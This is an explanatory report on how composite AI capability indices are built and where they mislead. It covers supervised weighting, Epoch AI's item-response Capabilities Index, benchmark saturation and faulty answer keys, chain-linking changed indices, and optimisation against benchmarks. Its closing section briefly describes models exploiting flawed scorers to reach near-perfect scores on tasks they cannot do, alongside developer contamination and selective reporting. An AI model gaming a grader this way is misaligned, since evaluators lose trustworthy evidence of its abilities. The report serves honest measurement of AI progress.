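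Using levels instead of growth rates would hide the shortage, since nearly every AI series has risen along with revenue. If four indicators correlate with revenue at 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, a threshold of one half removes none of them and gives weights between 0.47 and 0.52. The index would have nearly equal weights but look as if the data had determined them. Growth rates avoid this, but the estimated weights would change more from one year to the next.

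Single errors also matter more in short series. *Robust Partial Least Squares Using Low Rank and Sparse Decomposition* (2024) notes that ordinary partial least squares is extremely sensitive to outliers, which is why robust versions exist. If, in one of 12 quarters, an indicator is 3 standard deviations above its mean and the target is 2 above its own, that quarter alone adds $3\times2/11$, or about 0.55, to their covariance. An inflated benchmark score in a quarter of unusually high revenue could therefore give the benchmark a large weight in every later value of the index.

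### Faults in the target

Even with unlimited data, the index would reproduce whatever is wrong with its target. Let the target be $y=F+b$, where $F$ is the ability that the analyst wants to measure and $b$ is everything else that moves the target. The covariance of an indicator with the target is then

$$\operatorname{cov}(x_j,y)=\operatorname{cov}(x_j,F)+\operatorname{cov}(x_j,b)$$

and the method can't distinguish the two parts. Suppose that revenue depends on ability and on marketing. A benchmark has a covariance of 0.5 with ability and none with marketing, while the number of media mentions has 0.1 with ability and 0.5 with marketing. Their covariances with revenue are 0.5 and 0.6, so media mentions get the larger weight. A threshold of one half widens the gap, giving media mentions 0.83 and the benchmark 0.55.

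Validation would not reveal the mistake, because media mentions do help predict revenue. The resulting index might forecast revenue well but measure ability poorly, and its name should make clear which it is meant to do. A faulty target therefore does more damage than one faulty benchmark in an equally weighted index, where the other benchmarks dilute the error.

### A version that could be tested

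The most promising design would use models as rows and time horizons or a later benchmark as the target. The analyst would take one configuration of each base model and average the benchmarks for each skill, leaving about five indicators. Before estimating the weights, the analyst would remove the release-date trend from both the indicators and the target. With 40 models and five unrelated indicators, the formula above gives a chance fit of 12%. The real figure would be higher because models from the same developer are not independent.

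An analyst building the index should use a single component and try only a few thresholds, choosing between them with models released before a fixed date. The weighted index should then predict the results of models released after that date better than an equally weighted index does, and better than release date alone. If it doesn't, equal weights are better, because they are simpler and can't overfit. They are also harder to exploit, since concentrated weights let developers raise an index by training for only a few benchmarks.

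The analyst would also have to decide how often to re-estimate the weights. In one-month inflation forecasts, the sparse method of Fuentes and colleagues kept between one and 104 of the 132 series, depending on the date. Changing the selection is useful in forecasting because it can drop indicators that no longer predict well. In an index of progress, it could raise or lower the score even if no model had improved. The weights should therefore stay fixed between published versions, and each new version should include recalculated scores for older models.

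## Item response models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal components and partial least squares both need a table of benchmark scores with few gaps. Epoch AI's table has many, because evaluators rarely run easy benchmarks on strong models or hard ones on older, weaker models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore uses item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken exams of unequal difficulty.

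### Capability, difficulty and slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI compares these to the ratings of chess players and chess puzzles. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast the expected score changes around that point. If $p$ is the expected score, taking the logit of both sides gives $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$, so each extra ECI point adds $\alpha_b$ to the logit.

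Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

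The logits of 80% and 20% differ by $2\ln 4=2.77$. Dividing this difference by each benchmark's slope gives the 34.7 points for WeirdML and 13.2 for ARC-AGI in the last row.

A benchmark's slope reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. If a model solves every question below its level $C$ and none above it, and the questions' difficulties follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with centre $D$ and spread $s$, then the share it solves is $\sigma\left((C-D)/s\right)$, so the slope is $1/s$. Under these assumptions, the middle three-fifths of WeirdML's tasks cover about 35 points of difficulty, and those of ARC-AGI only 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its level more sharply than WeirdML does, but is useful over a narrower range.

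### How shared scores link models

Three models and two mathematics benchmarks are enough to show how the method compares models that have no test in common. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains competition problems. An early ECI data set from Epoch AI had these scores:

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% |
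| GPT-5 (medium effort) | no score | 87% |

Assume for now that both benchmarks have the same slope $\alpha$. When two models take the same test, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their logits:

$$\alpha(C_{\text{4o mini}}-C_{\text{Llama}})=2.314-0.847=1.47$$

$$\alpha(C_{\text{GPT-5}}-C_{\text{4o mini}})=1.901-(-2.587)=4.49$$

GPT-5 is therefore 5.95 logit units above Llama 2-70B, and about three-quarters of that distance lies between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.

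The scores can determine only these relative distances. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every difference $C_m-D_b$ unchanged, and therefore every predicted score. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Whoever builds the index therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and the size of its units.

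If Llama 2-70B is set at 117 and GPT-5 at 150, the 5.95 logit units between them span 33 points, so the slope is 0.18. GPT-4o mini then scores 125, and the difficulties are 112 for GSM8K and 139 for OTIS Mock AIME. The formula also predicts the two scores missing from the table, about 2% for Llama 2-70B on OTIS Mock AIME and 99.9% for GPT-5 on GSM8K. Epoch AI, which used all its benchmarks and allowed their slopes to differ, put GPT-4o mini at 126.

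Two benchmarks can't be compared reliably using a single model's scores on both. Five models in the early data had scores on both benchmarks, and none solved more than 7% of the competition problems. If the slopes are equal, GPT-4o mini's results put the benchmarks 4.9 logit units apart, while the original GPT-4's results (92% and 1%) put them 7.0 apart. Small changes in a score near zero have a large effect on the estimate. If GPT-4 had solved 2% of the competition problems instead of 1%, its estimate would have been 0.7 lower. The full statistical model reduces such errors by combining many links, including indirect ones through other benchmarks.

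Ho and colleagues set the scale in their paper by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI rescales these scores to 130 and 150. One unit in the paper therefore equals roughly 24 ECI points, and WinoGrande's difficulty becomes about 87.

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point rise multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, whatever the starting score.

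### The original fit

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to their 1,324 scores by least squares. Each of the 179 models has a capability, and each of the 38 benchmarks has a difficulty and a slope. They fixed WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, which left 253 numbers to estimate, with about five scores for each.

The procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard algorithm then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. Without some penalty, a model that scored 0% on everything would have a capability of minus infinity. The fit takes a few seconds.

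Capability, difficulty and slope accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in a benchmark's scores ($R^2 = 0.71$) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the formula fits the scores used to estimate its parameters, which is easier than predicting new ones. The mean squared error across all benchmarks was 0.0098, equivalent to a typical error of about ten percentage points.

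Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted slightly better by $R^2$ (0.868 against 0.864) and slightly worse by a likelihood-based criterion, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either shape. But the choice affects what a point of capability means. Going from 90% to 95% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 55% with the straight line, but 3.7 times as much with the S-curve. The claim that equal ECI gains are equally impressive therefore depends partly on which shape is assumed.

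To draw each model's error bar, Ho and colleagues moved its capability away from the best estimate until the fitting error had risen by 5%. They chose the 5% threshold themselves, so the bars show which estimates are less well constrained but not the probability that the true value lies inside them.

### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every parameter. It made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly, according to its staff page *Alexander Barry*. The page lists the report on the change, by Emilia Álvarez and Barry, under 4 November 2026.

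The expected score $\mu$ still comes from the same formula. The new part is an explicit description of how far actual scores stray from it. Epoch AI assumes that they follow a beta distribution, a family of curves confined to values between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

$$2s_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

The model estimates a separate noise level $s_b$ for each benchmark. If $s_b$ is 0.1, scores vary by about 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, but by only 6 points around an expected 90%. The beta distribution's parameters are then $24\mu$ and $24(1-\mu)$, because $(1-4s_b^2)/(4s_b^2)=24$. This distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes scores of 0 to 0.001 and scores of 1 to 0.999.

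A benchmark's slope and noise determine how much influence it has. Near 50%, one ECI point changes the expected score by $\alpha_b/4$, so a single score estimates a model's capability with a standard error of about $4s_b/\alpha_b$. With noise of 0.1, the standard error is 5 points for WeirdML and 1.9 points for ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope. Statisticians weight estimates by the inverse square of their standard errors, which would give the ARC-AGI score about seven times as much influence as the WeirdML score. A benchmark's influence shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%.

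A benchmark gains influence on the index when its questions are similar in difficulty and its results agree with those of the other benchmarks. Epoch AI did not decide that abstract puzzles are seven times as important. This way of weighting benchmarks suits a reflective index but not a formative one. Epoch AI also describes harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability, but this can be true only for strong models, because weak ones all score close to zero.

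To fit the model, Epoch AI starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty and uses no information about release date, developer or compute. A sampling algorithm then draws thousands of sets of parameters, in proportion to how plausible each set is given the scores. Within each set, the difficulties must add to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1, which fixes the location and scale. Epoch AI converts every set to the ECI scale. An AI model's published ECI is the mean of its capability values across the converted sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values.

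Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because every draw puts them at exactly 130 and 150. Their capabilities are uncertain too, but the conversion moves that uncertainty into the other models' intervals, which describe positions relative to these two.

Precision varies widely among Epoch AI's values from September 2026, which were computed before the switch. The interval for GPT-5.1, a close successor of GPT-5, ran from 148.5 to 150.8, while the interval for StableLM 7B, a small model from 2023, ran from 33 to 72. Epoch AI has extended its data back to December 2021 but advises caution with values from before 2023, because few scores are available from that period.

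Overlapping intervals don't show how likely one model is to be better than another. In September, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Part of that uncertainty is common to both. For instance, if the hardest benchmarks are easier than estimated, both scores are too high, but their order may not change. In a Bayesian analysis, the probability that one model is more capable than the other is the share of posterior draws in which its capability is higher, provided that the statistical model's assumptions hold.

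The new method is also stricter about which models it includes. Ho and colleagues required scores on at least four benchmarks, at any level. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range are kept too. A leading model with 95% on twenty old benchmarks and 50% on three new ones would have no ECI until it scored between 10% and 90% on one more benchmark.

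### Have old values moved?

Because Epoch AI estimates all the parameters jointly, new data can change a model's ECI even if nobody has retested the model. The set of benchmarks has also changed. The early data set covered 147 models, 39 benchmarks and 1,123 scores, while Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks. The next table compares seven models' ECI values from that early data set, whose newest model dates from September 2025, with Epoch AI's values from September 2026.

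| Model | Early ECI | ECI in September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | −6.0 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.4 | 128.8 | +0.4 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | +5.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 137.6 | +1.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | +1.0 |

Well-known models moved by about a point or less, while the two oldest open-weight models fell by several points. The early value lies inside the later 90% interval for all seven models except Kimi K2, whose interval is 137.4 to 142.4. Both columns predate the Bayesian version, so the switch to it caused none of these changes.

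Because of these revisions, the difference between an old published ECI value and a new one can reflect both real progress and a change in the scale. An analyst comparing two models should therefore take both values from the same release.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula gives each model a single capability score, and its prediction errors reflect the further structure described earlier. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. It now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. A model that scores 160 in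 mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

The formula also treats all scores on a benchmark as results of the same test. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but many scores come from outside, where prompts, tools and computing budgets differ. When the paper's data had several results for one model under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models that people have tested often. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gap like the one between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would correspond to about 4 ECI points, though the model's other scores would reduce its effect on the model's index.

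Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI responds that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they include poor results as well as good ones. This argument is more convincing for recent models than for early ones, because Epoch AI took its scores on an additional set of older benchmarks from developers' own reports.

Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 150 and scores 2% on a new benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is 169 if its slope is 0.2, but 189 if its slope is 0.1. Scores that are all close to zero provide little evidence about which slope is right. Once stronger models reach the middle of the curve, the difficulty estimate becomes much more certain, and the ECI values of models tested on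 the benchmark can shift as the estimate changes.

The choice of benchmarks also matters, partly because Epoch AI fits whole-benchmark scores, whereas standard item response models use the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence, although the questions and answers would be the same. The split would also make the index look more precise than it is. If one score locates a model to within 5 points, the formula treats the two half-benchmarks as separate evidence and narrows the margin to about 3.5 points. Near-duplicate benchmarks have the same effect. Question-level data would solve the splitting problem, but for many benchmarks only the total score is available.

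Ho and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were by refitting the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the benchmark set. The estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 of the paper's units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference. The main trend therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but random deletion can't detect a bias that most of the set shares. Ho and colleagues believe that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of the work that has economic value.

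Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. The method requires scores between 0 and 1, which rules out tests that report only Elo ratings. The code is public, and users with different priorities can refit the model to another set of benchmarks or give some of them more weight, as long as enough models have taken several of the same tests to place the benchmarks on a common scale.

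## What saturation does to an index

An index responds less to progress once some of its benchmarks are saturated. How much less depends on how the index combines its indicators.

### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, because the scores of better models may still differ measurably later.

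They measure saturation by comparing the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$ with the uncertainty in that gap. For a benchmark with $n$ questions,

$$R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

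The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on the formula's use of $\sqrt n$, where ordinary sampling theory would use $n$. Akhtar and colleagues chose $\sqrt n$ to stop a few enormous test sets from dominating the results. On a 400-question benchmark with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, their formula gives 0.86, while using $n$ gives 0.05. When they switched to $n$ for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories, but the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.92. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than their count. The formula also leaves out the second condition, so some of the 29 may be stagnated.

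Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger test sets were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, in which more questions mean less assumed noise. Private test sets seemed no less prone to saturation, but the sample had only four.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues cite ARC-AGI as one that remained unsaturated. By July 2026, however, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*.

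### FrontierMath Tier 4 and its faulty problems

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from nearly impossible to saturated in 14 months. In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of it and most leading models solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, which puts the best score at launch at about 5%.

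Astra took a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* later gave the final figure as 42%. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, and Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public and don't count towards the score, so Astra missed one problem out of 41.

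Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the maximum score a model can get. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, the maximum on the old Tier 4 would have been 62%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% would have been half of that. The real maximum may have been higher, since a mistake in a problem's wording doesn't always change its answer.

At least one grading error lowered models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 Epoch AI found an error in the program that graded one problem. After regrading the old answers, it found that five model configurations had solved that problem.

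The June correction raised all scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Part of the rise from 31% to 97.6% therefore came from repairs to the test. The errors had distorted the gaps between models more than the rankings.

### Averages and standardised scores

In a plain average, a saturated benchmark contributes a constant. If four of ten benchmarks are at their ceilings and a new model gains ten points on each of the other six, the average rises by six points. If models had been gaining ten points a year on all ten benchmarks before those four saturated, the index would now rise 40% more slowly, even though progress on the other six had not changed.

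Standardising can make matters worse, because it magnifies the small differences that remain. On a 500-question benchmark where the leading models average 97%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.76 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is one point, chance accounts for 58% of the variance. On an unsaturated benchmark of the same length, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, chance accounts for 2%. Because standardising gives both benchmarks the same spread, four lucky answers on the saturated one raise a model's index as much as a 12-point gain on the other.

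Standardizing scores with the mean and standard deviation of a fixed reference group avoids this. If the standard deviation in that group was 15 points, four lucky answers add only 0.05 of a standard deviation. The benchmark then adds very little noise and almost no information, as in a plain average.

### Principal components and supervised weights

Principal component analysis gives a noisy benchmark less weight because noise lowers its correlations with the others, but the reduction can be modest. Suppose ten benchmarks would all correlate with one another at 0.8 without noise, and chance makes up 58% of the variance in four saturated ones. The first component still gives each of those four 70% of the weight of an unsaturated benchmark. Even when chance makes up 90% of their variance, each gets 37%.

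A saturated benchmark's weight also depends on which models are in the sample. If the sample runs from small, old models to the latest ones, the benchmark still separates weak models from strong ones. It therefore correlates well with the other benchmarks and keeps a high weight, although it can no longer rank the best models.

Supervised methods have a different problem, because their weights reflect how well each benchmark predicted the target in the past. Suppose a sparse fit kept two benchmarks, with weights of 0.77 and 0.64, and the first has since saturated. An advance that would once have raised both benchmarks by one standard deviation, and the index by 1.41, now raises the index by 0.64. The index loses 55% of its response, whereas an equally weighted index of ten benchmarks would lose a tenth if one saturated. Refitting would lower the saturated benchmark's weight, but only after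 the analyst had enough new data on the target.

### Information near the ceiling

An item response model handles saturation better because it expects scores to flatten near the ceiling. How much a score then reveals about capability follows from two quantities in Epoch AI's model. Let $p$ be the expected score, $\alpha$ the benchmark's slope and $\sigma_b$ its noise. One extra point of capability changes the expected score by

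$$\frac{dp}{dC}=\alpha\,p(1-p)$$

and, in Epoch AI's noise model, the variance of the score is $4\sigma_b^2\,p(1-p)$. The information is the squared sensitivity divided by the variance:

$$I=\frac{\alpha^2p^2(1-p)^2}{4\sigma_b^2\,p(1-p)}=\frac{\alpha^2\,p(1-p)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

For a given benchmark, the information $I$ is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$. A capability estimate based on a single score has a standard error of $1/\sqrt I$.

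| Expected score | Information, relative to a score of 50% | Standard error, relative to a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 64% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 36% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 2.3 |
| 98% | 8% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 4% | 5.0 |

About 13 benchmarks at 98% would provide as much information as one at 50%. The table is symmetrical, so a score of 2% is as uninformative as one of 98%. If its slope stayed the same, FrontierMath Tier 4 provided 24% of its maximum information about the best model of the day when that model scored 6.3%, 86% when it scored 31%, and 9% when it scored 97.6%. The benchmark was therefore most useful during the short period when the best model's score was in the middle of the range.

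The 8% figure uses only the mean and variance of the scores. Assuming the scores follow Epoch AI's beta distribution exactly, with noise of 0.1, raises it to about 19%, because the distribution's shape near the ceiling provides extra information. A few errors in the answer key can change that shape, so the extra information is unreliable.

The older version of the index relied much less on scores near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues minimised squared errors in the scores themselves, which makes the influence of a score $p$ proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. A score of 98% has 0.6% of the influence of a score of 50%. The newer model gives scores near the ceiling more influence because its assumed variance is smaller there.

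That assumption makes errors in the answer key more harmful. If 3% of the key is wrong, even a perfect model scores about 97%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula converts 97% to a capability 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty. That score will pull down the estimate for a model that is really 50 points above, unless the analyst first rescales the scores to the lower ceiling.

As benchmarks saturate, the intervals around the newest models' index scores should widen. Suppose a model takes ten benchmarks with equal slopes and noise, and scores 98% on eight and 50% on two. Its standard error is almost twice what it would be if it scored 50% on all ten, and the two hard benchmarks supply three-quarters of the information. The model's place on the index then depends mostly on whether it happens to be good at those two.

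Epoch AI's intervals from September 2026 fit this pattern. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is almost three times as wide as the one for the older GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 is also close to GPT-5, which anchors the scale, so saturation may not be the main reason for the difference.

### Replacing benchmarks

The usual remedy is to replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which changes the scale of a weighted average. Artificial Analysis did this repeatedly in 2026. Version 4.0 of its index averaged ten benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 led with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights to make version 4.1, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because it had saturated. Version 4.3, released in September, used a newer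 Terminal-Bench and replaced a banking test with one on business workflows. Its leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 53.

In a chart that joined these values, the best score would fall from 60 in June to 53 in September because the tests changed. Astra itself scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists a third value for Astra, 57.

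Statistical offices face the same problem when they replace old goods in a price index. They measure both baskets at the same date and use the ratio to join the two series, a method called chain-linking. An AI index can do the same with models that have scores on both versions. Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 and 50 on version 4.3, a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying Astra's 53 by 1.2 gives 64 on the old scale, three points above its actual score of 61 on version 4.1.1.

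The link fails to reproduce Astra's score because the two models didn't lose the same amount. Astra led Fable 5 by one point on the older tests and by three on the newer ones, though the small difference between versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 may have contributed. A better link would use many shared models of widely varying ability to estimate how old scores relate to new ones. Errors also accumulate across links. If each link had an independent error of two points, six links would produce an error of about five. Running the same models on the first and last versions would avoid this, but models weak enough to be informative on the old tests may score close to zero on the new ones.

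An item response model links benchmarks as part of its fit, but the link is only strong if some AI models score in the middle of the range on both the old and new benchmarks. Epoch AI's early data lacked such models for GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, but they contain a much stronger link between OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath's easier tiers. Nine model configurations were tested on OTIS Mock AIME and also solved at least 10% of the problems in those tiers. If the two benchmarks have equal slopes, these results place them between 2.7 and 3.9 logits apart.

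### Whether the scale has equal intervals

Even a perfectly linked index may lack a meaningful unit. A scale has equal intervals if a ten-point rise represents the same amount of change anywhere on it, as a ten-degree rise does on a thermometer. Critics argue that no AI index has equal intervals, and therefore that AI progress has no good y-axis. Benchmark scores show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others would fit that ranking equally well, as long as the models stayed in the same order.

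An item response model doesn't clearly solve this, because the spacing of its scale depends on the assumption that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and slope. As the previous section described, a clipped straight line fits the scores about as well. More fundamentally, equal steps in the odds of answering benchmark questions needn't be equal steps in usefulness. Going from 98% to 99% success may matter enormously for an autopilot, while a model that made a scientific breakthrough on 1% of its attempts would already be valuable.

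The objection is right about the intervals between scores, but many uses of an index need only the ranking. One is measuring how many months one developer is behind another. If a model released in November matches the best model from May, its developer is six months behind on any scale that preserves the ranking.

Rough forecasts also remain possible. A forecaster can choose the scale on which past progress was closest to a straight line, extend the line, and check the result against later models. This assumes that the pattern will continue, but it doesn't require the units to represent equal amounts of capability. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Longer forecasts are riskier because they depend more on the shape of the curve.

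### Linear and accelerating progress

Claims about the shape of progress are much less secure. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, in a roughly straight line. They also fitted a formula that converts capability $C$ into METR's time horizon:

$$\text{time horizon}=e^{\,3.69C-4.58}$$

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year on the index multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year, so the same models show linear progress on the index and exponential progress in time horizon. The claim that AI progress is linear describes the index, and the data give no reason to prefer the index's scale to time horizons as a measure of capability.

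Comparisons between jumps have the same weakness. In a version of the fit that included older models, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-3 a capability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.61 and the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 0.99, although many people had found the first more impressive. Taking logarithms of the three values keeps the models in order but makes the jumps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so there is no reason to prefer the logarithms, but they are equally consistent with the ranking.

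An acceleration is harder to produce by accident, because a smooth change of scale can curve a straight line but can't put a sudden bend in it. Ho and colleagues found such a bend in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The increase of 1.95 times fell just short of their twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. Their test also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

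Changes in the benchmarks could also have caused the bend. If one unit above GPT-4's level represented half as much improvement as one unit below it, steady progress would produce almost exactly this pattern. That is plausible, because developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, around the time researchers were publishing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. An index that increasingly measured those skills would have risen faster even if other skills had kept improving at the same pace.

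METR's time horizons seem to support a real acceleration, since their doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024. But METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer, from very short software actions to projects, so its trend could bend for a similar reason. A better test would be to run models from before and after April 2024 on the same benchmarks, using only those on which every model scores between 10% and 90%. If the bend appeared there too, new benchmarks and saturation could not explain it.

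## How optimisation against benchmarks distorts an index

Optimisation against benchmarks makes an index rise too fast, which is the opposite of saturation's effect. A developer can optimise for benchmarks without cheating, just by trying several training recipes and keeping the one with the best benchmark results.

### Four routes to a higher score

Contamination raises scores on questions that a model saw in training. Schools have had the same problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in South Carolina who passed answers to a statewide test to her geography students to improve her own performance rating. Training a model on reworded test questions can also raise scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), it raised scores on MuSR by up to 22 points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed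 flat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that a developer who repeatedly tests new versions on the same hidden questions learns about those questions from the scores, without seeing them.

Developers can also train on tasks that look like the test but share no questions with it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025) regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it distorts comparisons. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with the same training compute by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The lead vanished once the researchers gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions.

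Reporting only the best of many runs inflates a benchmark score, because the best run is usually a lucky one. On a 200-question benchmark, a model with a true success rate of 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the best of ten runs will average about 65.3%. If an index averages twelve such benchmarks, picking the single run with the best average inflates the index by about 1.5 points, because luck on different benchmarks partly cancels out. Picking the best run separately for each benchmark inflates it by the full 5.3 points.

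Private testing on a public leaderboard lets a developer select the version that scores best. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. In the paper's own test, two identical copies of another model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a gap well within the margins of error of about 20 points for each copy. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points from luck alone. The best of 27 different versions would gain more, because the developer would also be selecting for whatever arena voters like.

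A flawed scorer gives undeserved credit. A program that checks code on a few known inputs will accept code that works only on those inputs, and a language model used as a grader may give higher scores to long or confident answers. Flawed scorers can produce the largest errors, because a model that exploits one may score close to 100% on tasks it cannot do.

### Narrow gains and false gains

Some gains from optimising against a benchmark are real but narrow. A model trained on thousands of spreadsheet tasks may become better at spreadsheets and at nothing else. Testing the model on new questions of the same kind, and on a different benchmark from the same field, helps to distinguish narrow gains from false ones. A false gain disappears on the new questions, while a narrow gain remains there but disappears on the other benchmark.

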